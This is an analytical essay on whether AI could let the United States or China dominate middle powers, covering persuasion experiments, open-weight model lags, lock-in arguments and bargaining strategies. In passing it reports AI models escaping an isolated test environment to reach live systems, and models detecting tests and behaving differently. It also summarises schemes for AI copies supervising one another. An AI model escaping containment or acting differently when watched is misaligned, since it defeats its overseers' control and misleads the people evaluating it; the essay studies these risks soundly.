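In the experiments on political attitudes, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and received about eight hours' pay for preparation. They could also win bonuses of up to £1,000. Some later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place.

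| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could provide. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

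In the last experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase that professional canvassers achieved.

When the researchers contacted participants in the attitude experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

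Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a situation closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to it, participants used one of two versions for eight weeks. One was an ordinary assistant, and the other looked for natural openings to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. At the end, some users of the ordinary assistant had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds on the same subject.

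Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, this was equivalent to a shift in support of 1 percentage point from covert persuasion and 21 points from the open conversation. The 1-point shift was too small to distinguish from chance.

The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never saw the subject raised, even though the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Users who did see it raised changed their views only slightly. Users also rated this chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

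The comparison probably exaggerates the lasting difference between the two methods, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterward. If it faded as much as the effects in the British experiments, the 21-point effect would shrink to about 3 points. But both studies suggest that a hegemon could not easily control a foreign public by secretly changing a chatbot's instructions. A government that made the chatbot argue more often would be easier to catch, and Velez and colleagues point out that independent auditors could test for bias by asking the same questions repeatedly.

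A small effect could still matter in a close election. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won Brazil's presidency in 2022 with 50.9 per cent of the vote, so he would have lost if one voter in a hundred had switched to his opponent. But presidential votes are probably harder to change than opinions about basic income, and many Brazilians would not use the chatbot.

Officials may be easier to influence than voters. A civil servant who asks an assistant to compare tax policies has already raised the subject and may discuss it for an hour. That is closer to the open conversations that changed people's minds than to the chatbot's passing remarks about basic income. Neither experiment tested officials, who might know more about the subject and have colleagues to check the advice. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that AI suppliers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue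 for, even if everyone has equal access.

### Would finer tools leave more freedom elsewhere?

More precise control could sometimes be better for the weaker state. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada because of its planned tax on digital services. Canada dropped the tax two days later. If the United States could have pressured only the officials responsible for the tax, Canadian exporters would have faced less risk. American sanctions on Iran were also imprecise, and stopped European companies from doing business that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

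But if states could interfere with less harm to themselves, they would also find it worthwhile in more disputes. A government that must risk its whole trading relationship to change a foreign law will do so only if it cares strongly about that law. If it can delay a software update instead, it might also object to procurement rules, court appointments or a planning decision. The weaker government could then lose control of more decisions, even if each intervention did less damage.

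A hegemon would still need a reason to care about those decisions. Two months after the *Washington Post*'s report, *The Intercept* revealed that the NSA was recording almost every mobile phone call in the Bahamas. The agency's documents described using the calls to find drug traffickers and people smugglers, and contained no sign that Washington wanted to run Bahamian schools. A larger country with valuable industries would attract more interest, as Canada's digital tax did, but most of what its education ministry writes would still be useless to Washington or Beijing.

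Senior officials also have limited time, and they disagree with one another. AI could produce a daily list of a thousand foreign decisions that might affect American interests, but someone would have to decide which were worth a dispute. The government could delegate that choice to AI systems, but it would then face a new principal-agent problem in making sure those systems pursued its aims.

Detailed interference could make a client less useful to its patron. Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* describes Lake's argument that clients who depend heavily on a patron find it harder to make the local political deals they need to succeed. A prime minister who had to clear every compromise with Washington would have little to offer a coalition partner.

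Middle powers can also run their own models. An open-weight model on a government's own computers does not send its conversations to the developer, and the developer cannot switch it off. South Korea is paying domestic groups to develop models, and Brookings cites a count of eight notable South Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese ones. Japan's Noetra project is developing models for robots and factories, but it plans to use about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia, so Washington could restrict its future chip supplies.

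For confidential government work, however, a slightly weaker model may be good enough if nobody else can read its inputs and outputs. Having the best model matters more for finding software flaws than for drafting cabinet papers. A government can therefore avoid foreign control over its internal discussions more easily than it can avoid dependence on frontier AI in general.

### When more detail becomes a difference in kind

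A hegemon that could veto 50 Canadian decisions a year instead of five would have more control of the same kind, according to Lake's count of actions. Under Watson's categories, it would have moved from hegemony to dominion if many of the new vetoes concerned domestic affairs, even if each veto was minor.

Losing the ability to deliberate in private could also be a change in kind. Governments need privacy to bargain. Suppose a middle power would accept as little as 40 per cent of the gains from a trade agreement. A hegemon that did not know this might offer half to avoid a refusal. If it had read the cabinet's instructions to its negotiators, it could offer 41 per cent.

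Governments have lost this kind of privacy before. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. The *Washington Post* reported in 2020 that the two agencies had rigged the machines so they could read the messages. The United States monitored Egyptian communications this way during the Camp David peace talks in 1978, and read Iranian messages after revolutionaries seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. Reading these messages gave Washington an advantage but did not let it dictate the outcome, and Iran still held the hostages for 444 days.

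Diplomatic messages usually report decisions or ask for instructions. An AI assistant used throughout a government would also handle early drafts, legal doubts and arguments between departments. A hegemon with access to these could object to a policy while it was still a junior official's proposal. It could also discover a government's plans to depend on it less, such as talks with another supplier or an agreement among several middle powers to refuse the same demand. The weaker government would keep the legal right to refuse, but would find it much harder to prepare a refusal.

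The hegemon might influence officials without reading much of what they write. *The Silent Estate?* described how Finnish editors censored themselves without direct orders, and *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) discusses a similar "chilling effect" when people think AI is monitoring them. Officials who suspected their AI assistant of reporting to a foreign power might stop writing down options that would anger it. Ministers would then have fewer options to choose from and might never learn which ones had been left out.

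A government can avoid much of this danger by keeping its most sensitive work on its own computers or on paper, though it would lose some speed and perhaps some quality. That loss would be modest for a cabinet of 20 people but much greater for a civil service of half a million that has reorganised its work around a foreign assistant.

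## Whether AI-enabled dominance would last longer

Britain supervised the Indian princes for 129 years, and the Soviet Union controlled most of Eastern Europe for about 45. Weaker states outlived both periods of dominance, and a middle power could hope to outlive an AI-enabled hegemon's dominance too, unless AI removed the causes that ended the earlier ones.

### How dominance has ended

Cost is the most familiar reason dominance ends. In February 1947 Britain told the United States it could no longer afford to support the governments of Greece and Turkey. In January 1968, two months after devaluing the pound, it announced its forces would leave most of their bases in Southeast Asia and the Persian Gulf. AI could make dominance cheaper by replacing analysts, interpreters and eventually soldiers. It would do less to reduce other expenses, such as subsidies to allies, which Moscow provided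 by selling its allies cheap oil.

Sometimes the dominant power loses the will to continue. In 1974, after Portugal had spent 13 years fighting independence movements in Africa, army officers who were tired of the wars overthrew the dictatorship in Lisbon. All five of Portugal's African colonies were independent by the end of 1975. Autonomous weapons would not tire of a war or stage a coup. But leaders can also change their minds, as Gorbachev did when he ruled out using force in Eastern Europe, and perfectly obedient weapons would have followed that decision too.

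Revolts against a strong army usually succeed by making control expensive and dividing the people who enforce it, rather than by defeating the army outright. In February 1946 about 20,000 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied, which showed Britain that it might not be able to rely on Indian forces to hold India. AI probably weakens revolt more than any other cause of a hegemon's decline, because surveillance could identify organisers early and machines would not join the revolt. Strikes would also do less harm to a hegemon whose machines did most of the work.

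A rival can also end a hegemon's control. Between December 1941 and May 1942, Japan seized Malaya, Singapore, Burma, the Dutch East Indies and the Philippines, and the colonial powers never fully regained their authority after Japan's defeat. Japanese rule was often harsher than what it replaced, so a rival's success does not necessarily free the countries the hegemon controlled. AI would remove this threat to a hegemon only if the hegemon's lead became too large for any other country to challenge.

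Finally, the dominant power's technology can spread. Italy claimed a protectorate over Ethiopia under an 1889 treaty. In 1896, an Ethiopian army defeated the Italians at Adwa using modern European rifles, some of which Italy had supplied.

Removing some of these causes would make dominance last longer without making it permanent. Suppose each cause has an independent 1 per cent chance of ending it in any year. With *n* causes at work, the chance that it survives for *t* years is

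$$S(t) = 0.99^{\,nt}$$

If all five causes that could end dominance remain, it has about an 8 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. If AI removed three of them, that chance would rise to 37 per cent, but the chance of lasting 200 years would be only about 2 per cent. Dominance would be permanent only if every cause disappeared or the remaining risk kept shrinking year after year.

### The lock-in argument

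Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution built on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue almost any goal for millions of years. They assume that AGI exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They call a feature of the future "locked in" once events have settled a question that was previously open. They argue that such long-lasting institutions are feasible, but mostly leave aside how likely they are.

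Such an institution would first have to preserve its goals. An AI system that had learned the founders' views in detail could explain what they would have wanted in a situation they never imagined, which a written constitution cannot do. The institution could store this system and start a fresh copy whenever a new question arose. It could easily correct storage errors by comparing copies. If three copies each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a particular error, the chance that at least two contained it would be about three in a million.

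The institution would also need loyal workers. Coups usually succeed because soldiers or police officers take part or stand aside, and AI systems could replace both groups. Those systems might still change as they learned about the world. To guard against this, the institution could regularly reset them to a tested state and use copies that had learned less to supervise the others. For important decisions, it could consult several copies and show each the evidence in a different order. If an argument repeatedly led the systems away from the original goals, the institution could keep them from seeing it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophical and technological progress.

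It would then have to stop outsiders from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues think this might take only enough surveillance to prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction, growing into a rival or escaping into space. They also consider assigning an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching 52 million South Koreans around the clock would cost about $4.5 trillion a year, more than twice the country's output. If computing became 100 times cheaper, the bill would fall to about $45 billion, close to what South Korea spends on its armed forces.

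The argument depends on reliable alignment, meaning that AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this than of the ability to store information. They expect a dominant institution to find alignment easier than today's companies do, because it could settle for human-level AI and use slow, expensive methods of checking it. This expectation depends on their assumption that the institution has no military or economic rival. A hegemon competing with another AI power would have to keep improving its systems and could not spend years testing each one. The argument therefore applies to a hegemon with a decisive strategic advantage, and much less to one that merely has the best models or the strongest army.

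Someone would also have to choose which goals to preserve. American presidents have wanted very different things from Europe, and AI systems that obeyed whoever held office would carry out each new policy, including a decision to withdraw. Dominance would survive changes of leadership only if one government prevented its successors from changing its aims. Extending leaders' lives would probably not be enough. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but *AGI and Lock-in* also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would rule for only about four more years if dictators did not age.

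A hegemon could start by spending only enough on stability to last a few decades, then use that time to develop methods that would keep it in power for centuries. The yearly risk in the earlier calculation could keep shrinking in this way.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

The United States has had a monopoly on a revolutionary weapon before. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. During those four years the Soviet Union helped communist parties take power across Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and blockaded West Berlin. The United States responded to the blockade by supplying the city by air. It also sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs.

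The United States showed restraint partly because its arsenal was small. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later, and in April 1947 President Truman learned that none was ready for use. Even after the stockpile reached about 50 in 1948, military planners doubted it could stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. The United States had also cut its forces from about 12 million people to 1.5 million. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted the United States to threaten war while it still had the advantage. But Truman opposed a preventive war, and American leaders doubted the public would support one.

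American officials disagreed about how long the US nuclear monopoly would last. In 1944 the scientific advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned that another country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as many as 20, partly because he believed it lacked good uranium ore. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for one.

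Spies helped end the American nuclear monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Moscow details of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. Soviet engineers still had to obtain uranium, build reactors and learn to extract plutonium. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two, so without it the monopoly would probably have ended in the early 1950s.

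The monopoly also affected Britain, an American ally. British scientists had worked on the wartime project, but in 1946 Congress barred the US government from sharing nuclear secrets with any other country. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. The United States resumed close cooperation in 1958, once Britain had shown that it could build nuclear weapons on its own.

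### How far the comparison applies to AI

The nuclear case suggests that a technological lead may end sooner than its owner expects, and before the owner has worked out how to use it. Some features of AI could shorten a lead further. Fuchs's information was useless without reactors and factories, whereas a thief who copied a model's weights could run the model on any sufficiently powerful chips. Rendall and colleagues cite arguments that espionage could make any advantage in AI short-lived.

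Other differences between AI and nuclear weapons favour the leader. The Soviet Union did not have to match the American arsenal, because even a few bombs that could reach their targets would make attacking it much more dangerous. AI offers no obvious equivalent, since a model that was the world's best a year ago may give little protection against today's best. AI may also help its owner improve it faster than others can, while atomic bombs could not help design better ones. And a country with far better AI might be able to find a rival's laboratories and sabotage their computers without starting a war, whereas the United States could barely see the Soviet programme and could do little to disrupt it.

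Which of these differences matters more depends on how fast AI improves itself. If progress remains gradual and followers stay a few months behind, an AI lead may be even harder to keep than the US nuclear monopoly of 1945–49. If AI research becomes automated and very fast, that monopoly is a poor basis for predicting how long an AI lead would last.

### How closely open-weight models follow

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score as each of the best open-weight models. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

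Other researchers have found similar lags. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, collects its estimates in *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested only cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the lag was six to ten months through most of 2025 and has since narrowed.

| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag |
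|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 93 days |

These estimates use different tests, so they do not show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. They may also be too low. Raschka points out that AI companies could have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. A hegemon's government might have access to those models.

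An average can also hide a large gap in the abilities that matter most for power. When Moonshot released the weights of an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, it was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure. It did much worse in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British institute and its American counterpart. In one part, each model had to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, and the leading American models completed 28.5.

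The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results from them. Kimi K3 also completed the full network attack in one of its ten attempts, and its own safeguards did not block the attempts. A model well behind the best can still be dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

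A middle power that downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro could keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing did. But it would need to keep getting new models to stay only three months behind, and the best of these come from China. If Beijing told its companies to stop publishing, middle powers would have to rely on American open-weight models, which trailed by about six months in December 2026, or build their own.

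### Imitation and its limits

Chinese companies may also depend on the models they are trying to catch up with. In "distillation", developers train one model on the answers of another, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Z.AI, which makes GLM, of doing this on a huge scale since at least late 2024. The agencies said the companies had used proxies and shared subscriptions to get around restrictions, and had greatly shortened their development times.

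Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use. Both governments have a stake in how others see the dispute, and the advisory does not establish how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation.

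If the agencies are broadly right, distillation keeps the American lead short only while foreigners can query American models. A hegemon that kept its best systems for its own use would stop others from copying them this way, though its companies would lose foreign sales. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Distillation also does more to help a follower approach the leader than to help it overtake. The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly without overtaking the United States, but a country that is always three months behind in AI may remain vulnerable.

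### Elections and unreliable machines

A US election could end or soften American dominance without any action by middle powers, but they do not control the result, and it could also make matters worse. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. A president who could govern with AI police, soldiers and officials would need the cooperation of far fewer people to stay in power. The rest of the world would then lose one of the most regular ways American policy changes.

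The companies building these systems do not yet control them well enough for the lock-in argument to work. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained login credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski object to the common description of the models as having "gone rogue" and blame the people who had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the environment. On either explanation, a hegemon could not yet trust such systems to police other countries for decades without supervision.

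Rendall and colleagues add that advanced models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently as a result. Good test results may therefore be poor evidence of how a model would behave as a soldier or an official. Even a system that initially shared its makers' aims might later stop sharing them, especially if it had to compete with powerful systems that did not share them.

These failures make a lasting hegemony harder to build, but they would not necessarily help middle powers. Finnveden and colleagues think that if people never solve the alignment problem and keep building more capable AI, the likely result is a world ruled by AI systems that nobody controls. If the United States lost its autonomy in this way, Canada would not regain autonomy as a result.

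### Dependence that cannot be outlived

In 1940 the Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The United States and many other governments refused to recognise the annexation, and Baltic diplomats continued to represent their countries in Washington for half a century. Non-recognition did little for people living under Soviet rule, but it meant that in 1991 the three countries could restore their independence as states that had never legally ceased to exist. Their legal sovereignty eventually had practical value because the occupation was temporary.

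International law generally treats foreign rule as something that should end. Military occupation does not transfer sovereignty, and the Hague Regulations of 1907 require an occupier to respect existing laws as far as it can. The United Nations placed 11 territories under foreign trustees after 1945 to prepare them for self-government or independence, and the last, Palau, became independent in 1994. The Vienna Convention of 1969 makes a treaty void if one state obtained it through an unlawful threat of force. Such rules can matter even when nobody can enforce them at the time, because a later government may be able to, but under a permanent hegemon no such government would come to power.

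Theorists of domination disagree about whether permanent domination differs in kind from temporary domination. For Pettit, a state exposed to another's arbitrary power is unfree from the first day, so longer exposure prolongs the same wrong. Duration matters more in Lake's theory, because subordinates can leave the bargain he describes. If they could never leave, the bargain would become what Krasner calls imposition, and later generations would live under terms they had no chance to refuse. John Stuart Mill argued similarly in 1859 that a person should not be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would give up every later choice.

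The possibility that dominance will end also affects how states behave while it lasts. A hegemon that may need help in 30 years has some reason to treat weaker states decently now, and weaker states have reason to keep training diplomats, engineers and officers who could run an independent policy later. In 1944 Moscow took a 50-year lease on a naval base near Helsinki, but it returned the base in 1956. Finland had kept an army and a government able to take it over. Finns would have had much less reason to maintain them if they had been certain that Soviet power would last forever.

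A middle power might not be able to tell how long a hegemony would last. One that would collapse after 40 years could look the same for the first 20 as one that would last for centuries. If Finnveden and colleagues are right that a dominant power could make itself more secure in stages, those early decades would also be other states' best chance to stop it.

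## Whether a dominant power could bind itself, and what middle powers can bargain for

Middle powers could bargain for a promise of future good treatment early in an AI-enabled hegemony, while the United States or China still needed their chips, data centres and diplomatic support. But the stronger state might break that promise once it no longer needed their help. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

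In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. The last warheads left in 1996, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Ukraine had traded its main bargaining asset for a promise it could not enforce, though keeping the warheads might not have protected it, because it had never controlled the codes needed to fire them.

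In simple terms, a hegemon gains by keeping its word if

$$\frac{B}{r} > G$$

where *B* is the yearly value of its allies' help, *r* is the rate at which it discounts future benefits, and *G* is what it would gain by breaking the promise. Suppose the help is worth $100 billion a year and the discount rate is 5 per cent. Keeping that help is then worth $2 trillion, and the hegemon would not give it up to gain $500 billion. If AI cuts the value of the help to $10 billion a year, keeping it is worth only $200 billion, and breaking the promise pays. The figures are invented, but they show why a lasting agreement needs some other way to hold the hegemon to its word.

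### How the United States bound itself after 1945

At the end of the Second World War, the United States made nearly half of the world's manufactured goods. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry writes that the winner of a major war can dominate weaker states, abandon them, or build an order they are willing to join. He argues that the United States chose the third course and reassured weaker states by limiting its own power through binding institutions.

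NATO kept American troops in Europe and put allied officers on the same staffs, which made it harder for Washington to abandon its allies or surprise them. Because the United States was a democracy, allies could also lobby Congress and often see a change of policy coming. In return, the allies accepted American leadership. Ikenberry calls such exchanges "hegemonic bargains" in Democracy Journal's *A World of Our Making*. The leading state also has a selfish reason to accept limits, because it expects its advantage to shrink, and rules that others have accepted may go on serving it afterwards.

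American alliances survived the end of the Cold War, although many theorists had expected them to lose influence once the Soviet threat was gone. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry (1998) attributes their survival to American restraint and the binding effect of institutions.

In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller (2001) doubts that such institutions effectively limit a hegemon's power. The Suez crisis supports this criticism, because shared membership of NATO and the IMF did not protect Britain from American pressure. Glaser (2019) objects that theories of a liberal order look mainly at relations among its members and neglect states outside it. That neglect matters because the United States may have treated its allies well partly to keep them on its side against the Soviet Union.

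Ikenberry's *Reflections on After Victory* (2019) revisits the argument in light of the Iraq War and President Trump's attack on the postwar order. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's authorisation. From 2017 it blocked new judges for the World Trade Organization's appeals body. By December 2019 the body had too few members to hear new cases, so the United States could escape the organisation's rulings without leaving it.

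Institutions probably made American power easier for other states to accept, by making it more damaging for the United States to break its commitments. But that deters only a state with something to lose. A hegemon that expected its AI lead to last forever would have no decline to prepare for, and one without rivals would not need allies against them. Binding institutions are therefore most likely to work if states create them before anyone gains such a lead, though they are least likely to survive once a state has one.

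### What middle powers can withhold

Several middle powers supply things the AI industry cannot easily get elsewhere. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Zeiss in Germany supplies the mirrors for these machines. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the leading AI chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory those chips need, and Japanese companies dominate the light-sensitive chemicals used in chipmaking.

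The AI industry's dependence on TSMC is growing. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* reports that AI chips made up 9 per cent of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometre process in 2025, and gives projections of 60 per cent for 2026 and 90 per cent for 2027. But TSMC also depends on the AI industry, since it would lose most of the customers for that process if it withheld AI chips.

The United States also has power over these suppliers. ASML's most advanced machines use a light source made in San Diego, and American export rules can cover foreign-made equipment that contains American technology. Since 2019 the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling those machines to China, largely because Washington asked it to, so the best-known chokepoint a middle power controls has so far mostly served American policy.

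Using a chokepoint can also destroy it. In 2019 Japan restricted exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and screens. Korean companies found other suppliers and developed substitutes, and their imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride, one of the three, fell by more than four-fifths in two years. China had more success in October 2025, when it threatened to restrict exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Within weeks the United States agreed to lower some tariffs and suspend an export rule, and China delayed its restrictions for a year. China could withstand American retaliation much better than the Netherlands could.

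### Forethought's two-stage plan

Forethought proposes a plan for democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. Forethought expects American companies to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. But it thinks the United States cannot be sure of beating China without its allies.

In the first stage, middle powers would try to keep as much economic and military leverage as they could. They would demand the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. In return, they could host data centres in exchange for guaranteed access,
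buy so much AI that companies would lose heavily if they cut them off, invest in those companies, and support American foreign policy. Forethought also wants them to build up industries that AI needs, such as robotics and batteries, and to keep any second-strike capability they have.

Most of these measures would influence AI companies more than the American government. In June 2026, Anthropic wanted to keep its foreign customers but had to cut them off within hours of being ordered to. Companies with valuable data centres abroad would have more reason to lobby against such an order, but they might not be able to prevent it.

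Forethought therefore wants middle powers to have an alternative supplier and sees China as the only candidate. Middle powers would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if Washington refused them adequate access to frontier AI. Forethought admits that this is far outside what governments would now consider. CEPA's *Europe Dominates AI's Plumbing* calls a European technology partnership with China a potentially "catastrophic mistake", because Beijing would use it to gain political influence. Marks, in *Chokepoints Cut Both Ways*, writes that the Gulf states do not see China as a substitute protector.

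A threat to turn to China works only if Washington believes it, and the middle powers with the most valuable chokepoints are among those least able to change sides. Japan relies on American protection against China, and Taiwan could hardly threaten to supply the state that claims its territory. Washington might believe Brazil, which faces no military threat from Beijing.

Washington might also accept the exchange and abandon it later, once superintelligence had made allied chips unnecessary. To lock in the agreement, Forethought suggests that allies should eventually be able to disable American data centres if the United States withdrew access. This resembles the old practice of exchanging hostages, in which a ruler left a son at another court as security for a treaty.

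Data centres can serve as hostages for an American promise only while the United States would suffer from losing them. If it could replace them quickly, the guarantee would weaken just when allies needed it most. Allies would also have to be willing to attack a nuclear-armed state over a broken agreement, and Washington might doubt that they were. The arrangement would expose Americans to the kind of power that middle powers want to escape, and in a crisis, a government that feared losing its computers might attack first.

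If these measures failed and the United States was on course for total dominance, middle powers would first demand a pause in AI development. Forethought expects that Washington might refuse. They would then demand that American developers build superintelligence that would refuse to attack other states or interfere with their sovereignty, though it could still make the United States much richer than everyone else. Optimistically, Washington would lose little it wanted, and would gain economic cooperation and a lower risk of war.

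Forethought also raises serious objections to its own proposal. A refusal would be binding only if the American government could not remove it by retraining the AI, switching it off, building a more powerful one, changing the law or destroying the computers that ran it. The United States would have to give a machine permanent political and military power, which might seem insane to Americans. Other governments would struggle to verify the arrangement because, besides inspecting how developers trained the AI, they would need to know whether people with other AI systems could overpower it. Forethought compares this to predicting who would win a civil war.

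Forethought expects any such transfer of power to be gradual, with no clear moment when people could no longer take it back. A middle power would therefore not know when it had become safe. Its leverage would also shrink each year, so Forethought recommends starting with smaller demands. Middle powers could ask Washington to publish the rules that developers give to powerful AI systems in its government, and to require military AI to obey international law. These steps would be useful, but a later president could reverse them.

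### Four futures and four options

No government yet knows how much such leverage will be worth. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) sorts possible futures by how fast the best models improve and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
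| **Slower progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, companies with enormous computing power make major advances and learn to stop others from copying them. The United States can keep the best systems from foreigners and has reason to, so a middle power needs to supply something the United States would miss. If cheap models are instead nearly as good as the best, withholding the best does less harm, and a country's success depends more on how well it uses the models it can get.

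*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) advises middle powers to compete at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This is good advice while they have access, but a country that had reorganised its hospitals around an American model would suffer more from losing access than one that had not.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider supply-chain chokepoints valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in the dangerous ones. But a country cannot acquire one quickly. They cite Taiwan, whose investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s took decades to give the island its present importance.

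Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) offers four options.

| Option | What the country does | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Becomes indispensable in one part of the supply chain | The Netherlands, with ASML | Foreign buyers may acquire the company, or the market may change |
| Align | Commits to one superpower in exchange for access | The United Arab Emirates | The superpower's priorities may shift |
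| Share | Pools money and bargains with other states | The European Union | Members must trust and discipline one another |
| Hedge | Combines several suppliers with some systems of its own | Japan | It is expensive, and every supplier may grow suspicious |

Britain's experience shows how a country can lose a specialism. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. At the time, many people took the sale as a compliment to British AI. Chatham House now considers it a major strategic loss and wants governments to be able to block such acquisitions.

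Alignment can be a milder form of the Vassal's Wager, a bet that one superpower will win and show goodwill. Chatham House recommends written agreements on when the superpower may suspend access. But Washington has not offered all its partners clear terms. The American AI Exports Program promotes packages of American AI technology abroad, and GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) describes officials choosing which groups of companies to support based on a vague notion of the national interest.

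Hedging fails when the alternative suppliers are not good enough, or when a government discovers too late that its data and software work with only one supplier. It also cannot remove dependence on both superpowers at once. *The Great AI Game*, published by the Austrian research institute oiip, concludes that other states can choose only between "different forms of managed dependency".

### A frontier model for $500 billion

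A group of middle powers could reject that conclusion and build a frontier model together. In *The Moonshot* (2026), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, but describes the figures as rough guesses.

| Item | Cost, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres for them | 275–300 |
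| Payments to keep voters, regions and industries on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying the useful parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computing power at the start | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents to help write the code | 3 |

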